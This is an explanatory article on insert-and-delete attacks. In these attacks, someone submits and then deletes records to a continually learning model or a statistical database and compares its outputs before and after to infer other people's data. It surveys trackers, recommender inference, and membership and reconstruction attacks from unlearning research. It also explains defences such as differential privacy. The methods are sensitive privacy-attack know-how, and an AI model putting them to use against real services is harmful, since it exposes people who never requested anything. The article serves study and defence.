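# Insert-and-delete attacks on models that learn from user data in real time

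## How a model learns from users, forgets on request, and can be probed by doing both

An insert-and-delete attack exploits a machine-learning system that trains on its users' data and removes that data when they ask. The attacker submits records, has the operator delete them, and compares the system's outputs before and after each step. The comparison can reveal facts about other people whose records remain, and the same requests can also change the system's behaviour to suit the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to break in, because users can ordinarily submit data and ask for its deletion.

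### Models that keep learning

Engineers train most models once. They collect a dataset, adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model fits the data, and then freeze them. What users do afterwards doesn't change that model, though the operator may store records of it for the next version. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes this as the usual practice among providers of large language models, with a new release every few months.

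Online learning updates a deployed model continually as new records arrive. Its textbook form is online gradient descent, the method that Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal (2025), in *Online Learning and Unlearning*, start from. Let $z_{t-1}$ be the current parameters and $f_t$ the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on record number $t$. The update is

$$z_t = \Pi\left[z_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla f_t(z_{t-1})\right].$$

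The gradient $\nabla f_t$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the model steps in the opposite direction, and $\eta_t$ sets the step size. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the parameters within an allowed region. The formula uses only the previous parameters $z_{t-1}$ and the newest record. Deletion is difficult mostly because $z_{t-1}$ already contains the influence of every older record, so an operator could wipe those records from its disks without changing any later output.

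Recommendation systems have learned continually from user data for years. *Monolith* (2022) describes a system that matches what each user saw with what the user then did, feeds the result to a model that is still training, and copies the new parameters to the live service on a schedule. *CS3* (2026) reports a recommender that usually goes from user log to updated model within an hour, and often in about 30 minutes. Language models update more slowly. Jain reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab, the model that suggests edits in the programming editor Cursor, and collect the data for the next. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports a cycle of about five hours for Cursor's larger coding model.

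A "record" in these systems is often a user action, such as accepting or rejecting a suggestion, and each person contributes a tiny share of the data. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and each Composer cycle draws on billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions. Short cycles let an attacker see results quickly, but when a cycle includes this much data, the attacker's contribution is a small fraction of the total.

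### What a deletion request can change

European and Californian law give people a right to have personal data deleted. An operator can respond in three increasingly thorough ways: it can erase only the stored record, also leave the record out of the next training run, or alter the live model so that the record no longer influences it. The third is the aim of machine unlearning.

Companies mostly promise to erase a user's data and exclude it from future training. Kota, in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, calls excluding a record from every later run "prospective exclusion". Kota argues that it is the right answer to an individual request because an operator can guarantee and audit it today, while unlearning is not yet reliable enough to support a legal obligation, but concedes that no enforcement case has tested this position. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement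 privacy settings?* says that when users of its chatbot Claude switch training off, their data stays in finished models and in runs already under way, but future runs omit it. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that deleted conversations would also stay out of future training. On 13 June 2026, Cursor's *Security* page told people who deleted their accounts that the company would not immediately retrain existing models but would train future ones without their data. By 24 June Cursor had rewritten the page and dropped that statement, so it is evidence only of the policy on 13 June.

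An attacker compares the model's answers before and after a deletion, so the more fully the operator removes the data's influence from the model, the more the attacker can learn. If the operator only erases a file, the answers stay the same and the attacker learns nothing from the request. If the operator excludes the data from the next training run, a difference can appear when that run finishes. Unlearning can produce a difference immediately.

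If an online learner starts each new version from the previous version's parameters, a record excluded from all future updates still affects the model through the updates it has already caused. Composer's engineers adjust the existing weights in each five-hour cycle, and it is unclear whether the resulting version counted as a "future model" under Cursor's June wording.

### Retraining, leakage and differential privacy

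The usual ideal for unlearning is perfect retraining, which means training a new model from scratch on the remaining records. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* with a system that publishes an exact sum. Retraining means adding up the remaining numbers again, but subtracting the deleted number gives the same answer with far less work. For an online learner, Hu and colleagues define the ideal as a replay of the whole training stream with the deleted record replaced by a blank, so that the model does not update at that step.

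Replaying a long stream for every request takes a lot of computation, so operators who want to alter a live model look to approximate unlearning, which takes less computation but only imitates the retrained model. One method that Hu and colleagues propose leaves the parameters where they are and adds random noise to hide their distance from the retrained ones. It relies on a bound that holds for well-behaved learning problems. Suppose a record moved the parameters by at most $\Delta$ when it arrived, and every later update multiplies the distance between two versions of the model by at most $\gamma$. After $\ell$ more updates, the remaining gap is at most $\gamma^{\ell}\Delta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 updates, that is about half a percent of $\Delta$. For some problems $\gamma$ is 1 and the bound never shrinks, and large neural networks do not satisfy the convexity conditions the bound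 requires.

Two kinds of leak recur in this subject. Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in the training data, which can be damaging by itself if, for example, everyone in the data has the same illness. Reconstruction means recovering the content of a record, or most of a dataset. A differencing attack can do either by subtracting one output from another. With the exact sum, anyone who sees the total before and after Alice deletes her number can calculate that number.

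The standard protection is differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Formally, an algorithm $A$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely. Algorithms meet the condition by adding randomness, for example by publishing a total plus a random number.

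A privacy guarantee for each output is weaker than one for the whole series of outputs. Suppose an operator publishes a noisy total, processes a deletion, and publishes the new total with the same random number added. Each total may be private on its own, but subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and reveals the deleted value. Cohen and colleagues mention an algorithm that fails this way because it reuses one random seed. Privacy for the whole series, called privacy under continual observation, is much harder to provide.

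### The adversary and its loop

The attacker in this setting controls a few accounts, queries the system as any customer can, and knows exactly what it submitted, but cannot see the model's parameters or anyone else's records. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, model this attacker as a curious user who requests a deletion and queries the model before and after it. They consider this access realistic because users need a way to check that the operator has removed their data. Their attacker also knows the model's architecture, the training and unlearning procedures, and the distribution the data came from, which is more than an outsider usually knows about a commercial product.

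The attacker submits a record, waits for the model to learn from it, and records the model's answers to a set of questions. It then has the record deleted, waits again, and asks the same questions again. It uses the difference between the two sets of answers to choose the next record, and repeats the process. If a hosted service withdraws the old model when the new one goes live, the attacker can still compare the two using saved answers, provided it chose its questions beforehand. Other people's records also arrive between the two rounds of questions, so the difference reflects everything else that changed in that time as well as the attacker's deletion.

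A small example from Cohen and colleagues shows what an attacker can extract through the loop. A system holds 23 numbers: ten 0s, twelve 1s, and one secret value $w$ that is either 1/4 or 3/4. It publishes the median, which is the middle value in order of size, or the lower of the two middle values when the count is even. The attacker owns one of the 1s, and somebody else owns $w$.

| | Records, in order | Position published | Median if $w$ = 1/4 | Median if $w$ = 3/4 |
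|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | ten 0s, $w$, twelve 1s | 12th of 23 | 1 | 1 |
| After the deletion | ten 0s, $w$, eleven 1s | 11th of 22 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Before the deletion, the output is 1 for either value of $w$, so the attacker learns nothing about $w$ from it. After the attacker deletes its own 1, the output equals $w$. By the usual standard, the operator handled the deletion correctly, because it recomputed the median exactly on the remaining records.

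If the system instead publishes the exact sum, deleting the attacker's 1 lowers the sum by 1, which tells the attacker only the value of its own record. Both systems process the deletion equally well, but they differ in how the response depends on other people's data. The sum falls by the same amount whoever else is present, whereas the median moves to the next value down, which belongs to another person. Since the attacker already knows its own record, anything new in the response has to come from the retained records, which nobody asked to delete.

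It also matters who is harmed. When Alice's deletion exposes Alice, one can argue that she weighed the risk and chose to go ahead. But the owner of $w$ made no request and may never learn that anyone else did. Cohen and colleagues consider this second kind of harm unacceptable, and it is hard to see what consent could excuse it.

The leak could be blamed on the choice of statistic rather than on deletion, because an exact median always equals some person's value. The paper acknowledges this objection and takes it to an extreme with a function that outputs nothing while the dataset has at least $n$ records and prints the whole dataset once the count drops below $n$. A single deletion then exposes everyone, but nobody sensible would publish such a function. The paper answers the objection with a proof about a task that an algorithm can perform privately once, but that leaks almost everything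 as deletions accumulate. Adding noise to each median would stop an attacker from reading values directly, as in the table, but the attacker can keep deleting and combine what the successive noisy medians reveal.

### What deletion adds to insertion

An attacker who can only insert data is already dangerous. In the example, the attacker could add a 0 instead of deleting a 1. The data would then be eleven 0s, $w$ and twelve 1s, and the lower middle value, the 12th of 24, would again be $w$. An attacker therefore doesn't need deletion to move the median onto someone's record, though deletion helps in other ways.

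The first advantage of deletion is that the attacker can undo a probe. An insert-only attacker can cancel its extra 0 by adding a 1, but ten rounds of this leave twenty fake records in the data, where they distort later readings and may alert a fraud team. An attacker who can also delete can insert and remove the same record indefinitely. Cohen and colleagues show how to reset a probe using only deletions. In their example, a system publishes how many items have a count that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The attacker owns copies of every item in multiples of three and wants to know whether someone else has submitted one copy of a certain item. It deletes two of its own copies, so that its holding leaves remainder 1. The published figure rises by one if the other person's copy is there and otherwise stays the same. Deleting a third copy makes the holding a multiple of three again,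 and the attacker can move on to the next item. Each question uses up three records. If the system also accepts new submissions, the attacker can instead put the two deleted copies back and lose no records.

Repetition helps most when outputs are noisy. If the disturbances from other users are independent between rounds, averaging 100 rounds cuts the random error to a tenth. This assumes that the target's record stays in place and that each reset restores the model's earlier state, which may not happen if the model has changed in the meantime.

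The attacker also chooses the timing. It can plant a record and delete it months later, when a person of interest has just joined or when few other changes are under way. It can also make adaptive requests, picking each deletion after seeing the last output. Suppose another user had added a further 1 to the median data, making 24 records. Deleting a 1 would then leave the published value at 1, and the attacker, seeing no change, would delete a second 1 and read $w$. Waiting weakens the attack on some online learners because, under the shrinking bound above, an old record has less effect left to remove than a fresh one.

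Deletion also destroys evidence, though seldom all of it. After an attack, an investigator may find that the operator has erased the records that made it work, as it had promised to. Cursor's *Delete your account* page, in a copy from September 2026, says that the company deletes all data within 30 days, and Anthropic removes deleted conversations from its back-end storage within the same period. But OpenAI may keep deleted chats that it must retain for security or legal reasons, or has already separated from the user's account, according to its *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*. An operator may also keep a log of requests, where a long run of submissions and deletions from one account would stand out.

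An attacker may want to change the model rather than extract information from it. In the median example, the deletion that revealed $w$ also lowered the published value from 1, which would suit an attacker who profits from a lower figure, even one with no interest in the owner of $w$. An attacker seeking information wants small, reversible probes and needs precise outputs, so an operator can hinder it by rounding the outputs or adding noise to them. These defenses do little against an attacker seeking to change the model, which wants a large, lasting effect and can do harm without reading the outputs.

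## Dummy records in databases and fake accounts in recommenders (1970s to 2011)

By 1970, computer scientists were already worried about attacks of this kind on statistical databases, which hold records about individuals but give some users only counts, totals and averages. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives the example of a hospital where doctors can open a patient's file but administrators see only summaries.

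A user of such a database describes a group, such as "female professors in mathematics", and the query program returns the number of matching records or the sum of some value over them. If the description fits only one person, the sum is that person's value. Designers therefore set a minimum group size $k$. They also had to refuse queries about very large groups, because a user could subtract the total for everyone except one person from the total for everyone to get that person's value. With $n$ records, the program returns a result only if the group has between $k$ and $n-k$ members.

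### The tracker

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that users can almost always get around this rule. Its example is a fictional college with 12 employees and $k = 2$, so the program answers only for groups of 2 to 10 people. The attacker knows that Dodd is the only female computer-science (CS) professor and wants her salary. The program refuses the direct query, so the attacker asks for the total salary of all women and then of all women who are not CS professors.

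| Employee | Department and position | In "all women" ($000) | In "women who are not CS professors" ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics, professor | 25 | 25 |
| Dodd | CS, professor | 15 | not included |
| Flynn | Statistics, professor | 22 | 22 |
| Irons | CS, student | 3 | 3 |
| Knapp | Mathematics, professor | 25 | 25 |
| **Published total** | | **90** | **75** |

The groups have five and four members, so the program answers both queries, and the difference between the answers is Dodd's salary of $15,000. The paper calls the second description an individual tracker and credits Jan Schlörer with the original version, which worked on counts. The attack depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone who knew only that Dodd was a woman in the CS department would get $18,000 from the same kind of subtraction, the combined salaries of Dodd and Irons.

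An individual tracker works for one person. Denning and colleagues also describe a general tracker, which works for everyone in the database. It is any group $T$ with between $2k$ and $n-2k$ members, here 4 to 8, so the college's seven men qualify. If $q(C)$ is the total over a group $C$ that is too small to query, then

$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - \left[q(T) + q(\text{not } T)\right].$$

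The first two terms count everybody once and the members of $C$ a second time. The bracket counts everybody once, so subtracting it leaves $C$. In the example, the men and Dodd together earn $119,000, the women (who already include her) earn $90,000, and the whole college earns $194,000. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives $15,000 again.

Raising the minimum group size $k$ does little to help. A general tracker can exist until $k$ exceeds a quarter of the database, and a program that reports nothing about groups smaller than that has little statistical use.

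In this method, the attacker changes the question and assumes that nobody adds or deletes a record during the attack. An insert-and-delete attacker can instead keep asking the same question and change the data.

### Changing the data instead of the question

Suppose the attacker can also add records to the college's database. It adds a fictitious female CS professor with a salary of $10,000 and asks for the total salary of female CS professors. The group now has two members, so the program returns the total, $25,000. The attacker subtracts the fictitious $10,000 to get the real professor's salary, $15,000. This takes one query and no tracker. The attacker can then delete the dummy record, restoring the college's data.

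Dummy records can also defeat rounding. Suppose the program rounds counts to the nearest multiple of five and reports 10, so the true count is between 8 and 12. The attacker adds matching dummies one at a time until the reported count jumps to 15. If that takes one dummy, the true count was 12, and if it takes five, it was 8.

Denning's *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980) cites an early source for the use of dummy records to defeat rounding, a reply by R. H. Karpinski in the trade magazine *Datamation* in October 1970. Five months earlier, the same magazine had published Hoffman and Miller's article on extracting a personal dossier from a statistical data bank, which Denning and Schlorer treat as the start of computer scientists' work on the problem.

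The attack remained a minor topic. Denning's textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982) lists "Insertion and Deletion Attacks" among five kinds of attack on statistical databases, but covers them in less than a page, compared with about six for trackers. The book also mentions a related attack on encrypted databases, which Bayer and Metzger called the "planted record problem" in 1976. In this attack, a user inserts chosen entries and studies how the stored ciphertext changes.

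An attacker can also find a salary without entering any records, by subtracting an earlier total from a later one. The college's four mathematicians earn $83,000 between them. If the department hires one person and the total rises to $104,000, the newcomer earns $21,000. Both totals cover at least four people, so a minimum group size of two doesn't stop either query. But the attacker has to know what changed between the queries. If two people joined, the subtraction gives only their combined salary.

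Denning and Schlorer were concerned about users who could both read statistics and update the data. They thought that if statistical users could not make updates, designers could probably ignore changes to the data. That seems too relaxed for exact totals, as the mathematics department example shows, though they also pointed out that rounding or noise makes small changes harder to see. Their distinction made sense in a hospital, where the operator could decide who had both kinds of access, but an online-learning service gives both to every customer.

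### Why the defenses suited data that stood still

Census agencies already knew how to protect published figures. The US Census Bureau distributed its 1960 data on tape as a random sample of one record in a thousand, so a snooper had at best a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching a given record to the right person. Denning explains that this method didn't work for ordinary databases because a small fixed sample of a few thousand records would be statistically worthless and soon out of date.

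Agencies that published tables used cell suppression instead. They withheld each entry that would expose someone, then withheld enough others that nobody could work out the missing entries from the row and column totals. Finding a safe pattern takes a lot of computation, and Denning and Schlorer note that updates to a busy database can quickly make the pattern obsolete.

Auditing had a similar problem. Chin and Özsoyoğlu designed a program called Audit Expert that kept a record of every sum it released and checked whether a new one, combined with the old ones, would isolate a single person. For $N$ people, each check took time proportional to $N^2$, which was feasible for a small database. But according to Shieh and Lin (1999), the scheme had to prohibit updates, because the time and storage it needed would otherwise have grown without limit.

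Partitioning deals directly with changing data. The operator divides the records into groups, none containing just one person, and answers queries only about whole groups. It processes changes in pairs so that successive totals never differ by just one person. If a group is too small, the operator can pad it with dummy records, but these distort counts and averages. Denning adds that forming new groups as records come and go requires extensive bookkeeping. Pairing also fails if the attacker supplies one record of the pair, because the attacker can subtract that record's contribution and learn the other person's.

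Denning proposed answering each query from a random sample of the matching records. A fixed rule based on the query's wording and the record determines whether each record is included, so an attacker who repeats a query gets the same answer and learns nothing new. In simulations where each record had a 15 in 16 chance of inclusion, tracker estimates of a target's value were wrong by about 440 to 590 percent on average.

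Denning's analysis assumed a static database, and the protection is much weaker without that assumption. When a new record is added, the rule still includes or excludes the same old records. Subtracting the answer before the insertion from the answer after it therefore cancels the sampling noise, as it does with a reused random seed. If the published answers have enough digits, the attacker recovers the new record's exact value whenever the rule includes that record, which happens 15 times in 16.

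The operator could draw a fresh sample for each query, but then the attacker could repeat the query and average the noise away. Researchers working on privacy under continual observation later studied this problem.

### Reading purchases from recommendations

Many shopping and music sites recommend products by collaborative filtering, which looks for patterns in what large numbers of users buy, play or rate. One common output is a list of related items, such as Amazon's "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought". Each list is in effect a public answer to a statistical query, and the site recomputes it as new purchases arrive. The lists may still seem harmless because, as Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues note in *You Might Also Like* (2011), they show relationships between items rather than facts about users.

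In their passive attack, the attacker watches the lists change. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2011), they write that item similarity is only indirectly related to individual transactions, but changes in it over time can reveal details of those transactions. A Mozart fan who plays a Justin Bieber song slightly raises the measured similarity between the two. An attacker who knows some of the fan's tastes can look for such changes.

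A made-up example shows why knowing several items matters. Suppose a reader owns five obscure books, each with about twenty owners on the site, and the attacker knows this. One day the same new title climbs in the related lists of all five. Five different owners could each have bought it that day, but a single buyer who owns all five books is a likelier explanation, and the attacker knows one such person. The method would fail with bestsellers, because one purchase among a hundred thousand hardly changes a list and many people own the same five books. The attacker also has to notice the change before other customers' activity obscures it.

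Princeton University's *Privacy*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists public ratings on the site itself and information from third-party sites as sources of the starting knowledge the attacker needs. According to the notes, this attacker only observes and does not buy anything, rate anything or create fake users. A passive attacker therefore leaves nothing in the data for the operator to find.

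The researchers used public data from Hunch, LibraryThing, Last.fm and Amazon. They also tested a system of their own on the Netflix Prize dataset, a collection of film ratings. *You Might Also Like* (2011), their summary on Freedom to Tinker, describes how changes in recommendations can reveal individual users' purchases and other transactions. The paper, quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Patterns in Aggregated Data* (2011), concludes that recommenders "may leak information" to an attacker with limited outside knowledge. The results show that such leaks are possible on commercial services, but not that every customer is exposed. People with unusual tastes and a partly public history are the easiest targets.

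### Fake accounts as dummy records

An active attacker can get a clearer signal by creating fake accounts. Shmatikov (2016), in *Inference Attacks*, distinguishes item-to-item lists, which are the same for everyone, from user-to-item recommendations, which depend on the account. The fake-account attack targets the second kind. Recommenders often produce these by finding the $k$ users whose histories most resemble the account's and recommending what those users liked.

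Suppose $k = 10$ and the attacker knows eight films that the target has rated. The attacker opens ten accounts and gives each one only those eight ratings. The ten nearest neighbors of any fake account are then the other nine fakes and, if nobody else has rated all eight films, the target. The fakes have no other films to contribute, so any recommendation must come from the rest of the target's history.

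The neighborhood of ten works like a minimum group size, and the attacker gets past it as it did at the college, by filling all but one of the places with records it already knows. The attack fails when the attacker's partial knowledge fits more than one person. If three other people have rated the same eight films, the attacker can't tell whose history it is reading, just as it couldn't tell Dodd from Irons. An operator could make the attack harder by using larger neighborhoods, which require more fake accounts, or by ignoring accounts that are nearly identical.

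These older attacks had much in common with the modern one. The attacker used their own records as probes, compared outputs over time, and learned about people who had done nothing to expose themselves. Fake accounts also removed the need for special access, since anyone could open one. The attacker didn't need to delete anything, but deletion would have let them learn about more people. If they closed one of the ten fake accounts, the next most similar user would take its place, and films from that user's history could start to appear in the recommendations, exposing somebody new as the falling median did.

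These systems also lacked a trained model that retains the effects of old data. A statistical database computes its answers from the current records, so a deleted record stops affecting answers at the next query. In a neighbor-based recommender, a deleted record stops affecting recommendations once the operator recomputes the neighborhoods. The operator of an online learner needs machine unlearning to remove a deleted record's effects.

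## Machine unlearning, and what comparing two models reveals about a deleted record (2015 to 2022)

Cao and Yang (2015) named machine unlearning in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They focused largely on speed, because retraining can take too long. One of their examples was Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, which took over a day to retrain after an attacker slipped a bad sample into its data. Their method removed the sample in less than a second.

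### Reaching the retrained model faster

The method works for models that depend on their data only through a small number of sums. Suppose a spam filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages, 300 of which contain the word "prize". It stores those two totals and estimates that 30 percent of spam contains the word. If someone withdraws one of the 300 messages, the operator subtracts 1 from each total, and the estimate becomes 299/999. Retraining would give the same estimate, but the operator would have to reread the other 999 messages. The time saved grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

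Many older algorithms can be written this way, including support vector machines and the naive Bayes method in the spam example. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* that neural networks can't. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a more general method called sharded retraining, or SISA. In Chen and colleagues' description, the operator splits the training data into separate shards, trains a sub-model on each, and averages the sub-models' predictions or lets them vote. After a deletion, the operator retrains only the sub-model whose shard held the record. With 5,000 records in five equal shards, that means training on 999 records instead of 4,999. To save more time, the operator can feed each shard to its sub-model in slices and store the parameters after each slice. The operator can then restart from the last version stored before the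 sub-model trained on the deleted record.

The privacy argument for unlearning was that after a complete deletion, the operator has a model it could have built without the record, so a person who queries that model learns nothing that depended on the record. This holds only if the person has no saved answers from the old model to compare.

Cao and Yang cited the attack by Calandrino and colleagues on recommender systems as a reason for unlearning, and wrote that it had inferred six purchases per user on LibraryThing with 90 percent accuracy. But a deletion gives such an attacker another pair of outputs to compare. Because Cao and Yang thought differential privacy was unsuited to services that need accurate results, they also added no noise to their sums, which left the sums open to differencing.

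### What an update reveals about the records just added

The first experiments that compared two versions of a model studied the effect of adding records. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) updated image classifiers as an online learner does, by training them a little further on new records. The attacker sends the same 100 inputs to the classifier before and after the update and subtracts one set of output probabilities from the other. The classifier outputs one probability per class for each input, so with ten classes the attacker gets 1,000 differences.

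The attacker then has to work out what kind of record would cause those differences. To learn this, it trains a shadow model, a stand-in for the target with the same architecture and similar data. It updates the shadow model 10,000 times, each time starting from the same version and using a different record, and notes how the answers change. It uses these 10,000 pairs of records and changes to train an attack model that takes the differences and outputs a guess about the record.

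On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the attack model correctly identified the class of a single record the operator had added 96 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On Instagram check-ins from New York, labeled by type of place, it was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for guessing. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it was right only 68 percent of the time.

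Salem and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the record. On CIFAR-10, their reconstructions had less than half the error of a random photograph from the correct class. The improvement on MNIST was smaller, at 22 percent, partly because different people's handwritten sevens look much alike.

The attack recovered much less from updates of 100 records. It correctly identified the most common class among the new CIFAR-10 photographs 29 percent of the time, about three times as often as chance. Its reconstructions were blurry, and one of an airplane showed only a vague aircraft on a blue background. On MNIST, its reconstructions were only 5.5 percent closer to the originals than the average image of each class. The attacker also knew how many records the update contained, which an outsider usually wouldn't. An attack model trained on updates of 10 records did far worse against updates of 100.

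In *SoK*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this attack and nine other reconstruction attacks on image models. None reproduced the training data exactly, and the researchers suspect that such attacks mostly capture general features of a dataset rather than the details of individual records. The 2019 results are therefore better evidence that an attacker can learn what sort of record arrived than that it can recover the record itself.

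### Detecting that a record was deleted

Chen and colleagues applied the comparison of two models to deleted records. Their attacker already has a candidate record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether the operator trained a model on it and later deleted it.

The attacker again starts with shadow models. It trains one on its own data, deletes a record, and retrains from scratch without it. It then queries both versions with the deleted record and saves the two lists of class probabilities. After doing this for many records, it repeats the queries with records that neither version ever used. It trains a classifier on these labeled pairs of lists to distinguish deleted records from those never used. To attack the real service, it queries the old and new models with the candidate record and gives both outputs to the classifier.

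If the old model gives the candidate's correct class a probability of 0.90 and the new one gives it 0.70, the model has probably lost an example that supported the answer. For an outsider, the probability might only move from 0.80 to 0.79, because deleting somebody else's record has little effect on it. The researchers tried several ways of presenting the two answers to the classifier. Subtracting them worked best on models that performed about as well on new data as on their training data. Supplying both lists of probabilities in full worked better on overfitted models, which do much better on the data they trained on, because the old model's confidence was already informative.

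They measured success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen deleted record higher than a randomly chosen outsider. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The table compares the attack with ordinary membership inference, which uses only the original model.

| Target model and data | AUC, original model only | AUC, both models |
|---|---|---|
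| Logistic regression, Instagram check-ins | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Decision tree, income data | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| DenseNet (a large neural network), CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| ResNet50 (a large neural network), CIFAR-10 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| Small neural network, MNIST | 0.496 | 0.511 |

Ordinary membership inference relies on overfitting. The logistic regression and the decision tree overfitted little, and an attacker with only the original model did no better than chance. An attacker who also had the model from after the deletion could easily pick out the same records, so the deletion exposed people whose records had been safe before it. Chen and colleagues conclude that their attack depends little on overfitting. That conclusion fits the simpler models better than the image networks, where the attack worked best against DenseNet, which overfitted most, and barely worked against the MNIST network,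 which hardly overfitted.

The paper also tests what it calls online learning. The researchers deleted 10 records from the check-in data (0.2 percent of the training set), added 10 new ones, and retrained a logistic regression. They report that the AUC fell only from 0.972 to 0.940. But 0.972 is also their figure for deleting a single record, and when they deleted 0.2 percent of the records without adding any, the AUC was 0.842. It is therefore unclear how much of the small drop came from the additions. Still, adding ten records did not hide the deletions in a dataset of this size.

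The test also differs from deployed online learning because the researchers retrained the model from scratch, whereas a live model continues training from its existing parameters. The experiment doesn't measure whether continuing from existing parameters makes a deletion harder to detect.

The attack grew weaker as the operator processed more of other users' deletions between the attacker's two visits, though with fewer than ten the AUC against logistic regression stayed at 0.84 or above. An operator that handles requests in large batches would therefore gain some privacy as well as save computation. Sharded retraining also weakened the attack, probably because averaging five sub-models reduces the influence of any one record.

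One version of the attack weakened only slightly when the model returned just the top class and its probability, with an AUC of 0.948 compared with 0.969 for the full list of probabilities. Returning only the class name lowered the AUC to about 0.55, though Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker can largely recover the hidden probabilities by other means. Training with differential privacy lowered the AUC to nearly 0.5 but made the model less accurate.

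An average like AUC can hide the people most at risk. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, found that tests on randomly chosen records understate the leak because models memorize some records much more than others. They unlearned selected short text sequences from a language model and, in the worst case, identified 54 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of sequences that had never been in the training data.

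That attack needs only the final model, because it uses traces that approximate unlearning has failed to remove. Better unlearning would stop it, whereas Chen and colleagues' attack works even after perfect retraining. Naderloui and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that an attacker never sees the original model. This assumption is reasonable if the operator releases a model only once, after unlearning, but not for a live service whose customers have already used the original.

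### Identifying and reconstructing the deleted record

*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) objected that the trained attack models in earlier work can find a deleted record without showing what exposed it. The paper used simple arithmetic instead, and defined two games between an adversary and an operator who retrains the model perfectly after each deletion.

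In deletion inference, the adversary receives two records from the training data and queries the model. The operator deletes one of the two at random and retrains the model. The adversary then queries the new model and tries to identify the deleted record, which random guessing would get right half the time.

In deletion reconstruction, the adversary receives no candidates. After querying both models, it has to produce the deleted record itself, or something close to it. If $e_i$ is the deleted record and $e$ is the adversary's answer, the attack succeeds with probability $\rho$ at tolerance $\varepsilon$ when

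$$\Pr[\mathrm{dis}(e, e_i) \le \varepsilon] \ge \rho,$$

where $\mathrm{dis}$ measures how different two records are. This is the harder game. An adversary that can reconstruct a record can usually win at deletion inference too, by checking which of the two candidates its reconstruction resembles.

The main attack on deletion inference uses the loss, $\ell$. Write $h$ for the old model and $h_{\text{del}}$ for the new one. For each candidate $e$, the adversary calculates

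$$\delta(e) = \ell(h_{\text{del}}, e) - \ell(h, e),$$

and names the record whose loss rose more. Training pushes down the loss on the records it uses, and after a deletion it no longer does so for the deleted one.

A made-up dataset of three numbers, 2, 4 and 12, shows the effect. The model predicts their average, which is the number that minimizes the total squared error. The prediction is 6 at first and 3 after the operator deletes 12.

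| Record | Squared error before (prediction 6) | Squared error after (prediction 3) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 1 | −15 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 12 (deleted) | 36 | 81 | +45 |

An adversary choosing between 4 and 12 correctly picks 12. Gao and colleagues prove a general rule for models that minimize total loss. The old model minimizes the total over all three records, so switching to the new model can't lower that total. The new model minimizes the total over the two remaining records, so the switch can't raise their combined loss. The loss on the deleted record must therefore rise by at least as much as the combined loss on the others falls. Here it rises by 45, and the combined loss on the others falls by 18.

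The rule applies to totals and can fail for an individual record. If the operator deletes 4 instead, the prediction becomes 7. The error on 4 rises by 5, from 4 to 9, but the error on 2 rises by 9, from 16 to 25. An adversary choosing between 2 and 4 would wrongly name 2 as the deleted record. Gao and colleagues could not prove in general when such cases are rare, so they relied on experiments.

On two small regression datasets, of 506 and 442 records, the attack picked the deleted record 99.8 percent of the time against linear regression and every time against decision trees. It was less successful against small neural networks, at 80.4 and 72.2 percent. Against a neural network that classified wines, it was right only 54.2 percent of the time, barely better than chance. When 100 images were deleted at once from training sets of 15,000 to 29,540 images, the attack could still tell a deleted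 image from one that remained in most cases.

The most striking reconstruction result involved a trigram language model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose the operator deletes the sentence "the clinic called Maria on Friday". The probability of "Maria" after "clinic called" falls, and so does the probability of "on" after "called Maria". The adversary collects every three-word sequence that has become less likely and joins those that overlap by two words. In 1,000 trials on a standard collection of English text, this method recovered the full sentence in the right order 97.3 percent of the time. Before the deletion, it would have been hard to separate one text sequence from the rest because the model's probabilities blended 42,068 of them.

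The attack as described queries every possible three-word sequence. The collection has 10,001 distinct words, so this means about a trillion queries to each version of the model, more than any service is likely to answer. Trigram models are also far simpler than the language models that companies deploy. The experiment is evidence of how much a deletion can expose in principle, but it provides little evidence of what an ordinary customer could extract.

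An adversary that knows part of a record can sometimes estimate the rest. In a regression, suppose it knows everything about the deleted record except the number the model was trying to predict, such as the price of a house. Gao and colleagues take the old prediction $\hat{y}$ and the new one $\hat{y}'$ and extrapolate:

$$\tilde{y} = \hat{y} + \lambda(\hat{y} - \hat{y}').$$

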